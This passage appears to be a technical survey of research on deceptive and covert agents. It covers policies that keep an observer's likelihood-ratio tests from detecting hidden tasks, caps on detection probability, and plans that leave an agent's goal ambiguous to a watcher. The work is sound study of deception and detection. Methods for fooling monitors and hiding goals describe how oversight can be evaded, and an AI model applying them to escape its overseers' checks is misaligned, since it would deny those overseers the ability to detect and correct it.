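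Because the problem is NP-hard, as Karabag and colleagues proved, a cleverer reformulation is very unlikely to avoid such growth in every case. The comparison with their earlier work is odd at first sight. A supervisor who sees less makes concealment easier for the agent but makes the *best* concealment harder to compute. (With a supervisor who sees every move, the NP-hard problem belongs to the supervisor: as Karabag and colleagues showed, it is the choice of a reference policy that best exposes deviations.)

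NP-hardness gives the observer little protection, though, because it concerns the hardest instances. Anyone can solve the corridor and vault examples by hand. An intruder also needs only a good enough policy, not the best one.

### Drawing one policy and keeping to it

As an approximation, Karabag and colleagues consider mixture policies. At the start of a run, the agent randomly draws one policy from a list of base policies and follows it to the end. Only the probabilities of drawing each policy are optimised. Karabag and colleagues show that this makes the deception problem convex, and they give an algorithm that converges to the best mixture.

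The convexity follows from a short standard argument. Let Qᵢ be the observation distribution of base policy i and wᵢ its weight. Because the agent never switches during a run, the mixture produces the reports y with probability

Q(y) = w₁Q₁(y) + w₂Q₂(y) + … + wₘQₘ(y).

This is linear in the weights, and so is the success probability, which is the weighted average of the base policies' success probabilities. KL(Q ‖ R) is convex in Q, so it is also convex in the weights, because Q is linear in them. The awkward sums over hidden histories appear only in the Qᵢ, which don't change during the optimisation.

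The vault agent can reach the optimum this way. Its list contains the policies "always use door 1 and exit 1" and "always use door 2 and exit 2", each with a divergence of 0.693 nats. Picking one of the two at random, with equal probability, reduces the divergence to zero. Averaging their action probabilities worked very badly because it let the agent enter through one policy's door and leave through the other's exit.

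How much mixing can save has a limit, however. The mixture's divergence equals the weighted average of the base policies' divergences, minus a saving:

Σ wᵢ KL(Qᵢ ‖ R) − KL(Q ‖ R) = Σ wᵢ KL(Qᵢ ‖ Q).

The right-hand side measures how much the reports reveal about which base policy the agent drew. With only m base policies to distinguish, the saving is at most log m per run. The vault agent saves the full log 2 because the entrance completely reveals its draw. But the divergence of a badly disguised policy usually grows with the length of the run, while log m stays fixed, so mixing a few such policies over a long run still produces a badly disguised policy.

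If a run consists of ten corridor trips and the agent gives equal weight to the base policies "always A" and "always C", it takes C on half its trips on average, as it wants. But the observer gets ten identical reports in every run, which an obedient agent would produce about once in 500 runs. The divergence is 6.24 nats, only slightly below the 6.93 nats of either base policy alone. If the base policies also include one that chooses afresh between A and C on each trip, the agent can put all its weight on that policy and bring the divergence to zero.

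The choice of which policies to list thus matters more than the choice of weights. In principle, a list of every deterministic policy with full memory would lose nothing, because over a finite number of steps any policy is equivalent to a mixture of these. But there are far too many to list. Even without memory, an MDP with 20 states and four actions in each has about a trillion deterministic policies. In practice, the agent has to leave most policies out. It may converge to the best mixture of the rest and still have an objective value well above the true minimum.

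Long report sequences also make it impractical to compute the sum in KL(Q ‖ R) exactly. The effect of adding a little weight to base policy i depends on the average log-likelihood ratio, log(Q(y)/R(y)), over runs of that policy. The agent can estimate this average for each base policy by simulating runs, then shift weight away from the policies with high averages, whose reports look most suspicious, as far as the success constraint allows. *Simulator-Driven Deceptive Control* (2023) also uses sampling to compute deceptive policies for nonlinear systems with continuous states, where no finite table of visit counts exists.

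The agent must also make a new draw for every run. If the vault agent drew once and used the same doors for ten runs, the observer would again have 6.24 nats of evidence, even though no single run would have looked wrong.

### When neither moves nor reports involve chance

Karabag and colleagues also study environments in which each action has only one possible outcome and each event produces only one possible report, though the reference policy may still be random. For this case, they give a randomised path-planning algorithm that generates a path for the agent in polynomial time and achieves the optimal value of their objective.

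The deterministic case is much easier because the agent can follow a simple procedure. It first samples an obedient run from the reference policy and notes the reports that run would produce. It then looks for a path that produces exactly those reports and also achieves the hidden task. If such a path exists, the agent takes it, and otherwise it follows the sampled run. Either way, the observer receives the reports of an obedient run, so the divergence is zero.

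In the corridors, the agent imagines a trip, then walks down A if the imagined trip goes down A and down C if it goes down B or C, which gives the policy (0.5, 0, 0.5). The vault agent imagines a run through one of the passages, then goes through the vault instead of that passage.

The search for a replacement path is quick. The agent goes through the imagined reports one at a time and records every state it could have reached while producing them, and whether it could have achieved the task on the way. With n states, it never has to keep more than 2n such entries.

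Let g be the probability that an obedient run produces reports for which a replacement exists. The procedure succeeds with probability g. If the agent insists on a higher probability ν, some divergence is unavoidable, and the smallest possible amount is

ν · log(ν / g) + (1 − ν) · log( (1 − ν) / (1 − g) ).

To achieve it, the agent produces reports that allow the task with probability ν instead of g, and otherwise keeps all reports in their usual proportions. In the corridors, where g is 0.5, the divergence per trip is 0.082 nats if the agent takes C on 70% of trips, 0.368 at 90%, and 0.693 if it takes C every time. By the conversion used earlier, with p = 0.01, suspicion reaches one half after about 56 trips at 70% and about 13 at 90%. An agent with only a few trips to make can therefore exceed g modestly without raising much suspicion.

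An agent that must succeed on every run can discard imagined runs until it finds one with a replacement, which takes 1/g attempts on average. This is slow only when g is so small that the deception is nearly hopeless anyway. At a divergence of 10 nats, for example, the agent would need about 22,000 attempts, and a single run would also multiply the informed observer's odds against the agent by 22,000.

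The swap fails when chance affects the agent's moves or the observer's sensor. An agent that might slip sideways can't commit to a whole path in advance. If the sensor is noisy, the agent can't choose what it reports. The agent can only influence how likely each sequence of reports is, and a step that gives one sequence the right probability may make others too likely or too unlikely.

The agent's own randomness, by contrast, is essential. Any particular sequence of ten "main" and "side" reports has a probability of 1 in 1,024 under the reference policy, so an agent that always produced the same ten would have a divergence of 6.93 nats, however ordinary the sequence looked. This figure assumes an observer who knows the planned sequence. A guard who did not know it would see nothing odd in the first run. The second run would be more suspicious, since an obedient agent has only a 1 in 1,024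 chance of repeating the first.

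## What does it cost to keep the chance of detection low?

Minimising the divergence keeps the evidence low only on average. Ma and colleagues instead cap the chance of an alarm, so their agent looks for a policy that will

maximise the expected reward, subject to P(the observer's test flags the run) ≤ α.

The cap α is the highest chance of detection the agent will accept, say 20%. To stay covert, the agent gives up the difference between the highest total reward it could get without the cap and the highest it can get under it. Later rewards count for slightly less than earlier ones in both totals.

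### The test behind the cap

To apply the cap, the agent has to know how likely each sequence of reports is. Ma and colleagues compute this from a hidden Markov chain whose hidden states alternate between environment states s and state-action pairs (s, a). From s, the chain moves to (s, a) with the probability that the agent's policy gives action a. It then moves to the next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). Both kinds of hidden state can produce a report.

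This models a normal user when given the reference policy and the agent when given the agent's policy. The observer flags a run if the log-likelihood ratio of its reports exceeds a threshold ε. In the grid experiment below, ε is 3, so the reports have to be about 20 times as likely under the agent's policy as under the reference policy. This threshold gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, because the likelihood ratio averages at most 1 over a normal user's runs and so can exceed 20 on no more than one run in 20. Ma and colleagues meant to model a detector that tolerates a fairly high rate of false alarms, and took ε from a χ² distribution at a 92% confidence level.

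### Why it can pay to count steps

Ma and colleagues prove that a policy with memory can earn more under the cap than any memoryless one. Their example has two states and two actions, H and T:

| State | H leads to | T leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 or 2, with equal probability | 2 |

The agent starts in state 1, takes two actions, and earns one point each time it plays H and ends up in state 1. A normal user plays H or T with equal probability. The observer sees the actions but not the states, and flags any run with two Hs. Suppose the agent accepts a 0.25 chance of being flagged.

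A memoryless agent has a single probability p of playing H in state 1. After a first H it is in state 1 again and has to use the same p, so it plays two Hs with probability p², and the cap forces p down to 0.5. In state 2 it should always play H, because one H after a T never raises an alarm. Its expected reward is

2p² + p(1 − p) + (1 − p)/2,

which comes to 1.0 at p = 0.5.

A better policy always plays H at the first step and plays it with probability 0.25 at the second. The chance of two Hs is again 0.25, but the expected reward is 1.25. No policy of any kind can earn more without raising that chance, because an agent that plays H first with probability q earns at most 1/2 + q/2 plus the chance of two Hs, and q cannot exceed 1. The memoryless agent does worse because it can make a second H less likely only by making the first one less likely too.

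This agent only needs to know which step it is on, not what it did or saw. It needs much less memory than the vault agent, which had to remember its door. The example therefore supports a narrower claim than the theorem's wording about finite-memory policies might suggest. For longer runs, Ma and colleagues keep the best memoryless policy until the last two actions and improve it there. Shi and colleagues give a similar example for an agent keeping a secret. Their better policy takes action a in the starting state and switches to b if the agent is still there a step later, while a memoryless policy has to use the same mixture of actions both times.

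### What the observer knows about the agent

The observer in this proof only counts Hs, but the informed observer in the formal problem knows the agent's policy. The 1.25-point policy produces H followed by T on three runs in four, compared with one in four for a normal user. An informed observer who flagged any sequence more than twice as likely under the agent's policy as from a normal user would catch the agent 75% of the time.

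But the theorem's conclusion still holds under the changed test. Against that observer, an agent with a 0.25 cap cannot give any action sequence a probability above one half. With a step counter, the agent can earn 1.5 points by playing H first and then choosing either action with equal probability, while the best memoryless policy earns about 1.35.

With a fixed threshold, the informed observer is not always the worst case for the agent, though Ma and colleagues intend it to be. Knowing the agent's policy guarantees the best test only among tests with the same false alarm rate. In the two-step example, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 4, because a normal user produces each of the four action sequences with probability one quarter. An informed observer with ε = 3 would wait for a ratio of 20 and never flag an agent that always played H. The observer who only counts Hs would flag that agent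 every time, but would also flag a quarter of normal users.

Work on covertness often assumes that the observer knows the agent's policy. In *Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection* (2026), an agent called Alice tries to detect a change in a communication channel without being detected herself, and the observer fully knows her policy. *Covert Vehicle Misguidance and Its Detection* (2024) instead sets up a zero-sum game between an attacker, who tries to steer a vehicle into an unsafe region unnoticed, and a detector, who looks for signs of the attack in the vehicle's path. The detector chooses its test strategically and doesn't need to be told the attacker's policy.

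Given enough time, the observer may not need to know the agent's policy. *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (Santi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers a controller who sends commands to a device that may take other actions instead. The controller sees every state but not the device's actions. It can count how often each state follows each other state and compare the frequencies with those it expects. If the device follows one policy throughout, and that policy changes the transition probabilities at all, the controller detects it with probability one over an unlimited run. If the policy leaves them unchanged, no test based on the states can detect it. For an agent with a fixed policy, a 20% cap on the chance of detection therefore makes sense only over a limited run.

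### Searching for a covert policy

Ma and colleagues search only for memoryless policies. They consider a search over policies with memory intractable because the agent would have to work out what to remember as well as how to act on it. Each state-action pair has an adjustable number θ(s, a), and in state s the agent picks action a with probability proportional to exp(θ(s, a)).

The method is a primal-dual policy gradient. It combines the reward and the cap in one expression,

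L(θ, λ) = expected reward + λ · (α − detection probability),

where λ ≥ 0 acts as a price on risk. In each round the algorithm simulates 800 runs, splits them into 20 batches, and after each batch nudges θ in the direction that increases L. It then updates λ once, upwards if the observer flagged more than a fraction α of the runs and downwards otherwise. An extra penalty discourages large changes in θ within a round, because runs simulated with the old policy are a poor guide to a very different one.

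The algorithm reduces the detection probability by making the choices that led to flagged runs less likely. It computes the gradient as if the set of suspicious report sequences were fixed, but each change in θ also changes that set, because the informed observer's test depends on the agent's policy.

Ma and colleagues claim only local optimality and leave a proof of convergence to future work. On a desktop computer, 400 rounds took about 24 hours. Adding a step counter to the state would let the same method find policies like the one that earned 1.25 points. But for a 50-step run on a grid of 100 cells with four actions, the method would then have to adjust about 20,000 numbers instead of 400.

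### The price on a grid

The experiment uses a 10×10 grid with some walls. The agent and the normal user start in the same cell. Their goals are in the same outer column, with the agent's in the corner and the user's seven cells from it. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, each action loses 0.2, and some cells carry a penalty of 2. A reward loses 5% of its value for every step of delay. A move can slip to either side, with equal probability.

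Three sensors each cover part of the grid. A sensor detects an agent in its own cell 80% of the time. The chance of detection falls by five percentage points for each cell of distance, and by a further 10 or 20 points where the surroundings give cover. A sensor therefore has a 55% chance of detecting an agent one cell away in the heaviest cover.

Without a cap, the observer detects the agent's best policy about 99% of the time at every slip probability. A randomised version that earns nearly as much brings this down to about 73%, so the first part of the reduction costs almost nothing. With a 20% cap, Ma and colleagues obtained these results:

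| Slip probability (each side) | Value without cap | Value with cap | Loss | Detection probability with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.76 | 6.3 | 6.8% | 0.168 |
| 0.10 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 8.9% | 0.089 |
| 0.15 | 4.2 | 3.47 | 17.4% | 0.088 |

The losses here are recomputed from the published values, and rounding in those values could explain why the results differ from the 7.5%, 9% and 18% that Ma and colleagues give.

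By standing still for one step, the agent would lose 0.2 points plus 5% of the value still to come. Concealment loses it about as much as a one-step delay at slip probabilities of 0.05 and 0.10, and a little less than a two-step delay at 0.15. That is a small loss for reducing the chance of detection from 99% to below 17%.

The loss in reward may be even smaller than the table suggests. At the two higher slip probabilities, the chance of detection was less than half the permitted 20%. An agent that could gain more reward by taking more risk would normally do so, and by then λ had fallen to zero, so the objective no longer penalized that risk. The algorithm stops once L barely changes, and it may have stopped too early or settled on a poor local optimum. Since all three policies satisfy the cap, the best value under the cap must be at least as high as the table shows, apart from simulation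 error.

The cap applies only to a single trip, though. If the agent with a detection probability of 0.168 made ten trips and the observer tested each one separately, the chance of at least one alarm would be 84%. With a detection probability of 0.088, it would be 60%.

Ma and colleagues also tested each policy at the slip probabilities it was not designed for:

| Policy designed for | Detection at 0.05 | Detection at 0.10 | Detection at 0.15 |
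|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.168 | 0.077 | 0.083 |
| 0.10 | 0.289 | 0.089 | 0.087 |
| 0.15 | 0.332 | 0.093 | 0.088 |

Every policy stays under the detection cap at the noise level it was designed for and at higher levels. The two policies designed for more noise exceed the cap when the grid is less noisy than expected, so an agent that overestimates the noise runs a higher risk of detection than it planned.

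Ma and colleagues hypothesize that random movement helps the agent hide, but three policies on one grid can't establish this. Nearly all of the fall in detection happens between noise levels of 0.05 and 0.10. From 0.10 to 0.15, detection of the first policy rises slightly, though within the margin of error. Ma and colleagues don't say whether they recomputed the normal user's policy at each noise level, which would change what the observer expects to see. Even if noise helps the agent hide, it makes the task harder, and the covert agent earns 6.3 at the lowest noise level but 3.47 at the highest.

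### An observer who can stop at any step

The cap limits the chance that the likelihood ratio is above the threshold at the end of the run. An observer who checks the ratio during the run can raise the alarm as soon as it crosses the threshold, even if later reports would have brought it back below.

Suppose the informed observer in the earlier coin example, with ten choices and a 0.7 chance of heads, flags the agent when the log-likelihood ratio exceeds 1. If it checks only at the end, it needs at least eight heads and catches the agent 38% of the time. If it checks after every choice, three heads at the start are enough, and it catches the agent 58% of the time. However, it also flags a fair coin 20% of the time instead of 5%.

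With a threshold of 3, the observer can check at every step and raise few false alarms. By a standard result on likelihood ratios, at most one normal user in 20 will ever have a ratio above 20. An observer on the grid would therefore have good reason to check at every step, but the cap on finished runs does not cover such checks.

Ma and colleagues describe a sequential test in which the observer accepts the agent as normal once the log-likelihood ratio is at or below ε. The ratio starts at zero, so with ε = 3 this observer would usually accept the agent after the first report. The experiment makes more sense if the observer applies a single test after the run is finished.

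The cap still gives the agent some protection against early alarms. Once the ratio has reached twice the threshold, the chance that it ends the run at or below the threshold is at most one half, so the chance of ever reaching twice the threshold is at most 2α. For the policy with a detection probability of 0.168, an observer who could stop at any time but waited for odds of 40 to 1 would raise an alarm on at most 34% of runs. The agent has no comparable guarantee against an observer who stops at 20 to 1.

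In *Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control* (Kim, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an agent controls a system with a position and a velocity. It adds small disturbances to its own movement so that the observer will draw wrong conclusions from the record. The observer sees both quantities in full and can raise an alarm at any of 20 steps. The agent caps the chance of an alarm at each step and chooses the strongest disturbance that satisfies every cap. In simulations at an intensity of 0.04, out of a maximum of 0.5, the chance of an alarm was below 2% at each step.

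Capping the chance of an alarm at 2% for each of twenty steps would still allow up to a 40% chance of an alarm during the run. In almost all of 500 simulated runs, however, the evidence stayed below the threshold throughout. For the same intensity, the mathematical guarantee is only that the chance of an alarm at each step is below 90%.

The low detection rate also depends on what the observer tests for. Kim and colleagues assume that the observer knows the pattern of the disturbance. However, the observer's test compares no disturbance with the pattern at full strength, and the agent applies a much weaker version. On average, the evidence points towards deception only if the actual disturbance is closer to the full pattern than to zero. An observer who knew the actual strength would run a more sensitive test.

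### When the agent is wrong about the test

Kim and colleagues built on *Adversarial Decision-Making in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Systems*, which doesn't cap the chance of detection. In that paper, the observer sees the agent's position but not its velocity. The agent's objective combines its ordinary control costs with a bonus for raising the expected log-likelihood ratio at a fixed final time. Unlike the covert agent on the grid, this agent wants a high ratio because it is trying to make the observer believe in a decoy pattern of movement.

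In one set of simulations, the agent's ordinary cost quadrupled from 0.33 to 1.32 as it put more weight on misdirection, while the expected log-likelihood ratio rose from about −97 to −70. At −70, the evidence is still overwhelmingly against the decoy pattern. The agent also calculates the ratio from its velocity, which the observer can't see, so it plans against a test the observer could not carry out.

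The observer can exploit such a mistaken picture. In the second half of the work, it has informants who can find out which decoy pattern the agent is using and replace it. The observer chooses a replacement that leads the agent to disturb its movements less, but is similar enough to the original to avoid suspicion. In one example, the expected log-likelihood ratio fell from 23.21 to between 0.04 and 5.00, depending on how the model penalised large changes. When the observer replaced the pattern repeatedly, two rounds were enough to bring the agent's movements close to normal. The researchers acknowledge that this works only if the agent accepts the altered pattern each time. Few observers will also have informants who can alter it.

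### Paying to learn the surroundings

All these agents know how their environment behaves. Hu, Jin and Yang (2026), in *The Price of Covertness*, consider a vehicle that has only a forecast of the current it is moving through. When the forecast is wrong, the vehicle has to correct its course, and the corrections make it easier to detect. Evidence against it builds up at the rate

D(x) + ρ(x) · P,

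where D(x) is the rate at location x without corrections, P is the variance of the vehicle's error about the current, and ρ(x) measures how much the corrections reveal there. The vehicle reduces P by measuring the current, and it learns more in some places than in others. Each further halving of P takes twice as much measuring as the one before.

It can therefore be worth taking a detour through an informative area first, even though the trip takes longer. The detour has to come early because what the vehicle learns can reduce only the evidence it gives away on the rest of the route. Staying covert may thus require extra time as well as giving up some reward, and a tight deadline can rule the detour out.

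Hu and colleagues limit the expected evidence over the whole trip instead of the detection probability. This covers observers who stop early, because they use only part of the full record. But it limits detection only loosely. By Pinsker's inequality, the detection probability exceeds the false alarm rate by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the expected evidence in nats. To guarantee a 20% cap on detection against every observer with a 5% false alarm rate, the agent would have to keep KL below 0.045 nats. The corridor agent that cut A and B in proportion gave an observer with the main-or-side sensor 0.072 nats in a single trip.

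## How does an agent hide which goal it has?

An agent can hide a single fact, such as its goal, its starting point or whether it visited a certain place, by behaving in a way that fits several possibilities. The behaviour doesn't need to look normal. For example, a convoy leaving a base can't pass for ordinary traffic, but its commander may still want to hide where it is going.

### Leaving several goals open

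Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, study this problem in classical planning, where every action has exactly one outcome. A state is a list of facts that are true or false, such as "block A is on block B". A goal is a set of facts the agent wants to make true, and a plan is a sequence of actions. The observer knows the starting state, the available actions and a list of candidate goals. After each action, a sensor turns the action and the resulting state into a report, and many different action-state pairs produce the same report.

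The observer updates its belief set after each report much as Fu's observer does, but it does not consider whether anyone with a sensible aim would have taken the actions. A plan is k-ambiguous if it achieves the agent's goal and the observer's final belief set contains states that satisfy at least k of the candidate goals. Only the final belief set counts, because the observer receives the reports after the plan has ended. The definition therefore does not guarantee that the goal stays hidden from someone who watches live and could intervene before the plan ends.

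An agent can sometimes hide its goal without extra effort, by changing only the order of its actions. In an example from Kulkarni and colleagues, a port has to load a sensitive crate onto a ship and also take delivery of new cargo. The observer knows the port's initial stock, but its sensors detect only that something was loaded or that something arrived. If the port loads the crate first, the observer can work out which crate it was. If the delivery comes first, the loaded crate could be part of the new cargo, which the observer knows nothing about.

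In an earlier version of the paper, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) give an example where the agent must do extra work. Four blocks stand in a tower, with B on C, C on A, and A on D. The agent wants A on B, and the decoy goals are B on C and D on C. The sensor reports whether the agent lifts a block from the table or from another block, and whether it puts it on the table or on another block, but not which blocks are involved.

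The shortest plan has six moves. The agent puts B on the table, puts C on the table, and moves A onto B. This gives the goal away: the observer can tell that A is now on one of the other blocks and that those blocks are all on the table, which rules out both decoys. The planner found a 12-move plan that leaves all three goals open. In fact eight moves are enough, because after the shortest plan the agent only has to pick up C and stack it on D. The same eight reports then have at least three explanations:

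| Goal | Moves 5 and 6 | Moves 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A on B (true) | A from D onto B | C from the table onto D |
| B on C | A from D back onto D | B from the table onto C |
| D on C | A from D onto B | D from the table onto C |

The example also shows a weakness of counting goals. B was on C at the start, so an agent with that goal would have had nothing to do. An agent that wanted A on B could have stopped after six moves. D on C is the only goal that requires all eight moves, so an observer who expects efficient behaviour would wrongly conclude that it was the agent's goal. That mistake helps the agent here, but in another problem the same observer might find that the true goal is the only plausible one of the k.

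An agent can also change what the observer sees. The 2018 version demonstrates this with a physical robot that adds either sugar or salt to a cup while a person watches. The robot distracts the person by asking them to stir, then picks up an unlabelled container of sugar. The person notices only that it picked up some ingredient.

### Searching for an ambiguous plan

The planner searches forward from the starting state, tracking both the true state and the belief that the reports so far would give the observer. At each step, it continues from the option with the smallest estimated distance to success. This estimate is the distance from the true state to the agent's goal plus the distance from the belief to the hardest of the k − 1 decoys. The search ends when the true state satisfies the goal and the belief contains all the decoys. If the search fails, the planner tries a different set of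 decoys, and as a last resort it lowers k.

An ordinary planner discards any second route to a state it has already reached. That is risky here because two routes to the same state can produce different beliefs, as the port example shows. The goal-hiding planner still starts this way because it is fast. In later rounds, it labels each option with the true state plus one other state from the belief, then two others, and so on, so it treats more routes as distinct. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that the full procedure finds an ambiguous plan whenever one exists, and in their tests most solutions came in the first round. In the worst case, however, n facts can produce 2ⁿ states and 2 to the power 2ⁿ beliefs. Deciding whether a plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory.

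An observer with the same planner could run it on every candidate goal and check which run reproduced the reports. To prevent this, the agent picks a random set of k goals that includes its own, draws one of them at random, and plans as if that were its real goal. It then looks for a different plan that gives the same reports but reaches its real goal, much as Karabag and colleagues' agent started from a hypothetical obedient run and looked for a replacement. Rerunning the planner now leads the observer to the randomly drawn goal, which is the real one only one time in k.

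Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that even an observer with unlimited computing power has at most a 1/k chance of inferring the true goal. This holds only if the observer had no reason to favour any goal beforehand. An observer who already thought the true goal 90% likely would still think it at least 90% likely afterwards, because the reports can only rule out other goals.

They tested the planner on three standard sets of planning problems, with 50 problems in each and five candidate goals per problem. The sensor reported only the type of action. These are the average plan lengths and computation times:

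| Problems | Shortest plan | Plan that leaves at least 3 goals open | Plan that leaves at most 2 goals open | Time for shortest plan | Time to leave 3 goals open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 9.6 | 12.33 | 12.4 | 0.99 s | 196.9 s |
| Delivery by truck and plane | 23.74 | 28.63 | 27.25 | 8.31 s | 206.13 s |
| Delivery with drivers | 11.16 | 14.33 | 13.5 | 1.54 s | 145.03 s |

Hiding the goal made plans 21% to 28% longer, and making the goal clear to an observer took nearly as many extra steps. Part of the extra length may come from the search method, which doesn't look for the shortest ambiguous plan. But the averages leave out the 6 to 11 problems in each set on which the planner ran out of time, and those may have needed longer plans.

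If the observer already knows the goal, the agent can still hide how it gets there. It looks for reports that fit at least three plans. For any two of these plans, at least a quarter of the actions in the pair must appear in only one of them. In the same tests, this made plans only 9% to 22% longer than the shortest ones.

### One plan for a friend and an enemy

An agent may have to hide its goal from one observer while showing it to another, like a footballer who feints past an opponent and signals to a teammate. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2020), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, consider a friendly and a hostile observer with different sensors, both known to the agent. With n candidate goals, they score a plan by

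(goals the hostile observer still holds possible − goals the friendly observer still holds possible) / (n − 1).

The best score is 1, when the hostile observer can rule out nothing and the friendly observer knows the goal.

The eight-move blocks plan achieves this score if the friend's sensor also identifies the block in the gripper. The friend sees that the agent put B on the table and never lifted it again, so B cannot be on C. The friend also sees that the agent never lifted D, so D cannot be on C. The only remaining goal is A on B. The hostile observer sees only the type of move, so it cannot rule out any of the three goals.

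This works because the friend sees something relevant that the hostile observer misses, even if the friend doesn't see more overall. If the hostile observer could reconstruct everything the friend sees, and both started with the same belief, every state the hostile observer considered possible would also be possible for the friend, so no plan could score above zero.

Kulkarni and colleagues compute such plans in two ways. The first is an integer program with yes-or-no variables for every action, state and report at each step, and for every state in each observer's belief. Constraints make these variables follow the rules of the environment and the belief updates, and a solver finds the plan with the highest score for a fixed number of steps. The second is a forward search that stops when it finds a plan after which the enemy still considers at least k goals possible and the friend at most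 j. Across three sets of problems, the integer program had the best average scores and the search came second, and both beat a planner that ignored the observers.

### How much do the reports give away?

A count of possible goals is open to the objection that Shi and colleagues raised against yes-or-no secrecy, because it ignores how likely each goal is. They measure secrecy by conditional entropy instead. If Z is the secret and Y the sequence of reports, the entropy of Z given Y is

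H(Z | Y) = − Σ P(y) Σ P(z | y) · log₂ P(z | y),

where the outer sum runs over report sequences and the inner one over possible secrets. Three equally likely goals give 1.58 bits, but three goals with probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% give only 0.16. The agent looks for a policy that maximises H(Z | Y) while still performing its task well enough. The probabilities P(z | y) are those of an observer who knows the policy, so the agent can't gain anything from the observer's mistakes.

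Suppose a courier is equally likely to have goal 1 or goal 2. The quickest way to goal 1 is the main corridor, the quickest way to goal 2 is a side corridor, and the wrong corridor costs an extra minute. The observer learns only which type of corridor the courier used. For either goal, the courier takes the slower route with the same probability:

| Probability of the slower route | Entropy of the goal, in bits | How often the observer guesses right |
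|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |

If the courier can accept an average delay of 15 seconds, it should take the slower route a quarter of the time. The first few detours add the most entropy, and taking the slower route on one trip in ten already provides almost half of the maximum. But entropy can overstate secrecy. Taking the slower route a quarter of the time gives 0.81 bits out of a possible 1, yet the observer still guesses right three times out of four.

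The detours help hide goal 1 only because a courier with goal 2 would sometimes use the main corridor, so the policies for both goals have to be designed together.

An agent can hide its own behaviour, such as whether it visited a vault, from an observer who knows its policy only if that behaviour varies between runs. If the agent visits on every run, the observer already knows that it visited, so the entropy is zero even if the observer has no sensors. If the task requires a visit on at least 90% of runs, the entropy cannot exceed 0.47 bits.

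For longer tasks, the agent can search with a policy gradient, as Shi and colleagues do. The gradient of the entropy has two parts:

∇H(Z | Y) = Σ ∇P(y) · H(Z | y) + Σ P(y) · ∇H(Z | y).

The sum with ∇P(y) favours report sequences that leave the observer unsure, and the sum with ∇H(Z | y) makes each sequence more ambiguous. The agent can estimate both by simulating runs and calculating how likely each secret is given the reports. The sum with ∇H(Z | y) accounts for how an informed observer reads the same reports differently when the policy changes. Ma and colleagues' method for covert policies leaves out the corresponding effect on the observer's test.

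### Steering what the observer believes

An observer may assume that the agent is heading efficiently for some goal, without knowing the agent's policy. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) studies such an observer. The observer sees only part of what happens, while the agent sees everything, including the observer's reports. The observer expects the agent to choose action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ). Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking a and then acting optimally, and a small τ means that the observer expects few mistakes. The observer then updates the probability of each state and goal using Bayes' rule.

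Because the agent knows this rule, it can treat each pair of a state and a belief as one larger state, as Fu's attacker did. The beliefs are now probabilities, so there are infinitely many possible pairs. Lepers and colleagues use an algorithm that simulates runs from the start and keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each pair it meets. It stops when the bounds for the starting pair are nearly equal. Deciding whether some policy can reach a given value within a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, so all known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

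Lepers and colleagues mainly want robots that inform people. In one maze with three possible goals, the observer can see the agent only in a single row of cells. An agent that loses points whenever the observer's belief is far from the truth walks to the leftmost visible cell and returns to it several times before heading for the left-hand goal. It scores −3.59, compared with −4.12 for an agent that takes a shortest path and ignores the observer.

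In a smaller maze, the agent gives the observer information about its goal by staying out of sight. An agent heading for the middle goal would probably appear in a particular cell at the second step, so when nothing appears there, the observer thinks the middle goal less likely. Hiding in a blind spot can therefore help the observer infer the agent's goal if the observer expects to see the agent at that moment.

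To hide its goal, the agent reverses the objective and is rewarded for keeping the observer's belief away from the truth. Lepers and colleagues discuss this only briefly and point out two difficulties. First, an agent rewarded only for hiding can stand still, so the objective must also reward reaching the goal. Second, the observer's rule assumes no deception. An observer who suspected deception would reason differently, and the agent would have to anticipate that, which turns the planning problem into a game.

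If an observer expects a courier to take the quickest route, a courier who always takes the slower one makes the observer certain of the wrong goal. But if the observer learns that the courier does this, the route reveals the true goal on every trip.

### An observer that learns

*Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* tests an agent against an observer that finds out the true goal after each path. The agent crosses a grid of 49 × 49 or 100 × 100 cells towards one of five goals, 400 times in a row. The observer is a neural network that the researchers first trained on shortest paths. It sees the agent's exact position at every step of the first 40% to 60% of the path, then gives a probability for each goal. Afterwards it sees the whole path and the true goal, and learns from both. Because the observer's view has no noise or blind spots, the agent can hide its goal only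 by starting along a path that could still lead to more than one goal.

After each crossing, the agent learns what probability the observer gave each goal. It then adjusts its policy to lower the probability of the true goal and to bring the five probabilities closer together, which is the same as raising their entropy. An agent that only does this always lags, because the observer has changed by the time the agent adapts to it. The method therefore also adjusts the policy after every two crossings, to find one from which the agent can adapt well to the observer's next changes.

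The other agents became steadily less deceptive. One used an earlier method that plans ambiguous paths against a fixed observer. It did well at first, but it kept taking much the same paths, and the observer learned them. The new method, designed for an observer that learns, kept changing its routes. The observer assigned the true goal the lowest probability throughout with this method, though its paths were slightly longer. In a separate test, a pursuer headed for whichever goal the observer thought most likely. It caught every type of agent more often after 400 crossings than after 50, but the increase was slowest with the new method.

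The researchers prove that, in principle, their method anticipates how the observer will learn. But in the experiments they simplified the calculation by dropping some of the second-order terms, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from anticipation. The observer also learns slowly, making only one small adjustment per crossing. It is also unclear from the description whether the true goal changes between crossings or stays the same for all 400. If it stays the same, an observer could ignore the path, repeat the last answer and be right every time after the first.

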